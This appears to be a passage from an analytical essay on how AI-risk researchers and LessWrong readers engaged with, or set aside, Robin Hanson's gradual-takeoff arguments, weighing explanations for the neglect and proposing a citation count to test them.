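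These reviews show that LessWrong discussed Hanson respectfully, but votes on whether a post was worth reading don't show that it changed anyone's mind about AI. For 2023 to 2026, "engaged" describes his reception on podcasts and in a few essays, while "tolerated" still describes it in most of the research.

### Innocent explanations

The silence is partly explained by people having already answered Hanson and found his case unconvincing. Yudkowsky had replied to nearly every major point by 2013, and nobody has a duty to repeat a rebuttal every few years. By 2022 many readers also had good reason to think that human-level AI was much closer than a century away, and the case for waiting is much weaker without that estimate. But this doesn't explain the silence about Hanson's predictions that AI designs would converge and that many companies would have similar systems. Those predictions held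 up well, and if researchers had already refuted them, Bergal would have had written arguments to show him.

Another explanation, only partly true, is that Hanson kept attacking foom after others had moved on. Much of his 2022 post assumes gradual progress and argues that even then AI coups and drifting values are no special reason to worry about AI. Kokotajlo replied about the coups, so the post did contain arguments that people who no longer expected foom could answer. But Hanson named only Yudkowsky and Bostrom as opponents, and he was puzzled by experts who rejected foom and still wanted to act early. Reading more of those experts' work, as Kokotajlo told him to, could have made their position less puzzling. He did read some work on AI risk, and told AI Impacts in 2019 that he had read almost all of its blog posts. Still, researchers such as Christiano would have found a general case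 for safety in the 2022 post but no discussion of their own arguments, which may explain part of the silence.

It doesn't explain why people who moved towards gradual takeoff seldom mentioned him, since they didn't need to rebut him and only had to say that he had held that view before them.

Hanson also spent much of his time on other subjects. The introduction to Hanania's interview lists seven of his posts on AI risk from October 2009 to June 2022, about one every two years, with none between February 2013 and February 2019. The list leaves out a few pieces, including his posts about *Superintelligence* and his reply on AlphaGo Zero. Even with those added, Hanson wrote about AI risk only occasionally, while many others had come to work on it full-time, and people tend to respond to whoever has written recently.

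These explanations leave less for Hanson's own theory to explain. He thinks his opponents answer critics according to their status. That may be true, and some people may also have kept their distance because of his reputation. But he gave AI Impacts no examples of the eminent critics he had in mind, and an occasional critic who hasn't read the recent work would probably get few replies in any field.

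### What a count would add

Most of this evidence consists of single cases, and someone could find others that point the other way. A researcher could check by collecting every substantial essay on takeoff from 2015 to 2022 that argues for gradual progress, and counting how many mention Hanson and how many mention Christiano. If half of those written after 2018 cite Christiano and one in twenty cites Hanson, writers were leaving out the earlier source. If the shares are similar, Christiano's omission was an exception and Hanson has less to complain about.

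The same researcher could test Hanson's claim about status by choosing ten critics, some famous and some not, and counting the replies each received per piece of writing. Counting total replies would make Hanson seem neglected just because he writes about AI only once every two years.

Counting citations and comments, even carefully, would mostly just show whether Hanson was set aside. It couldn't reliably distinguish engagement from toleration, because a citation can be a courtesy and fifty comments can all miss the point. For that, someone would have to read each reply, check whether it addresses a premise Hanson actually holds, and look for a later text or decision that changed as a result. Private conversations would still be missing. Karnofsky and Berger's meeting with Hanson is known in detail only because their foundation used to publish its notes.
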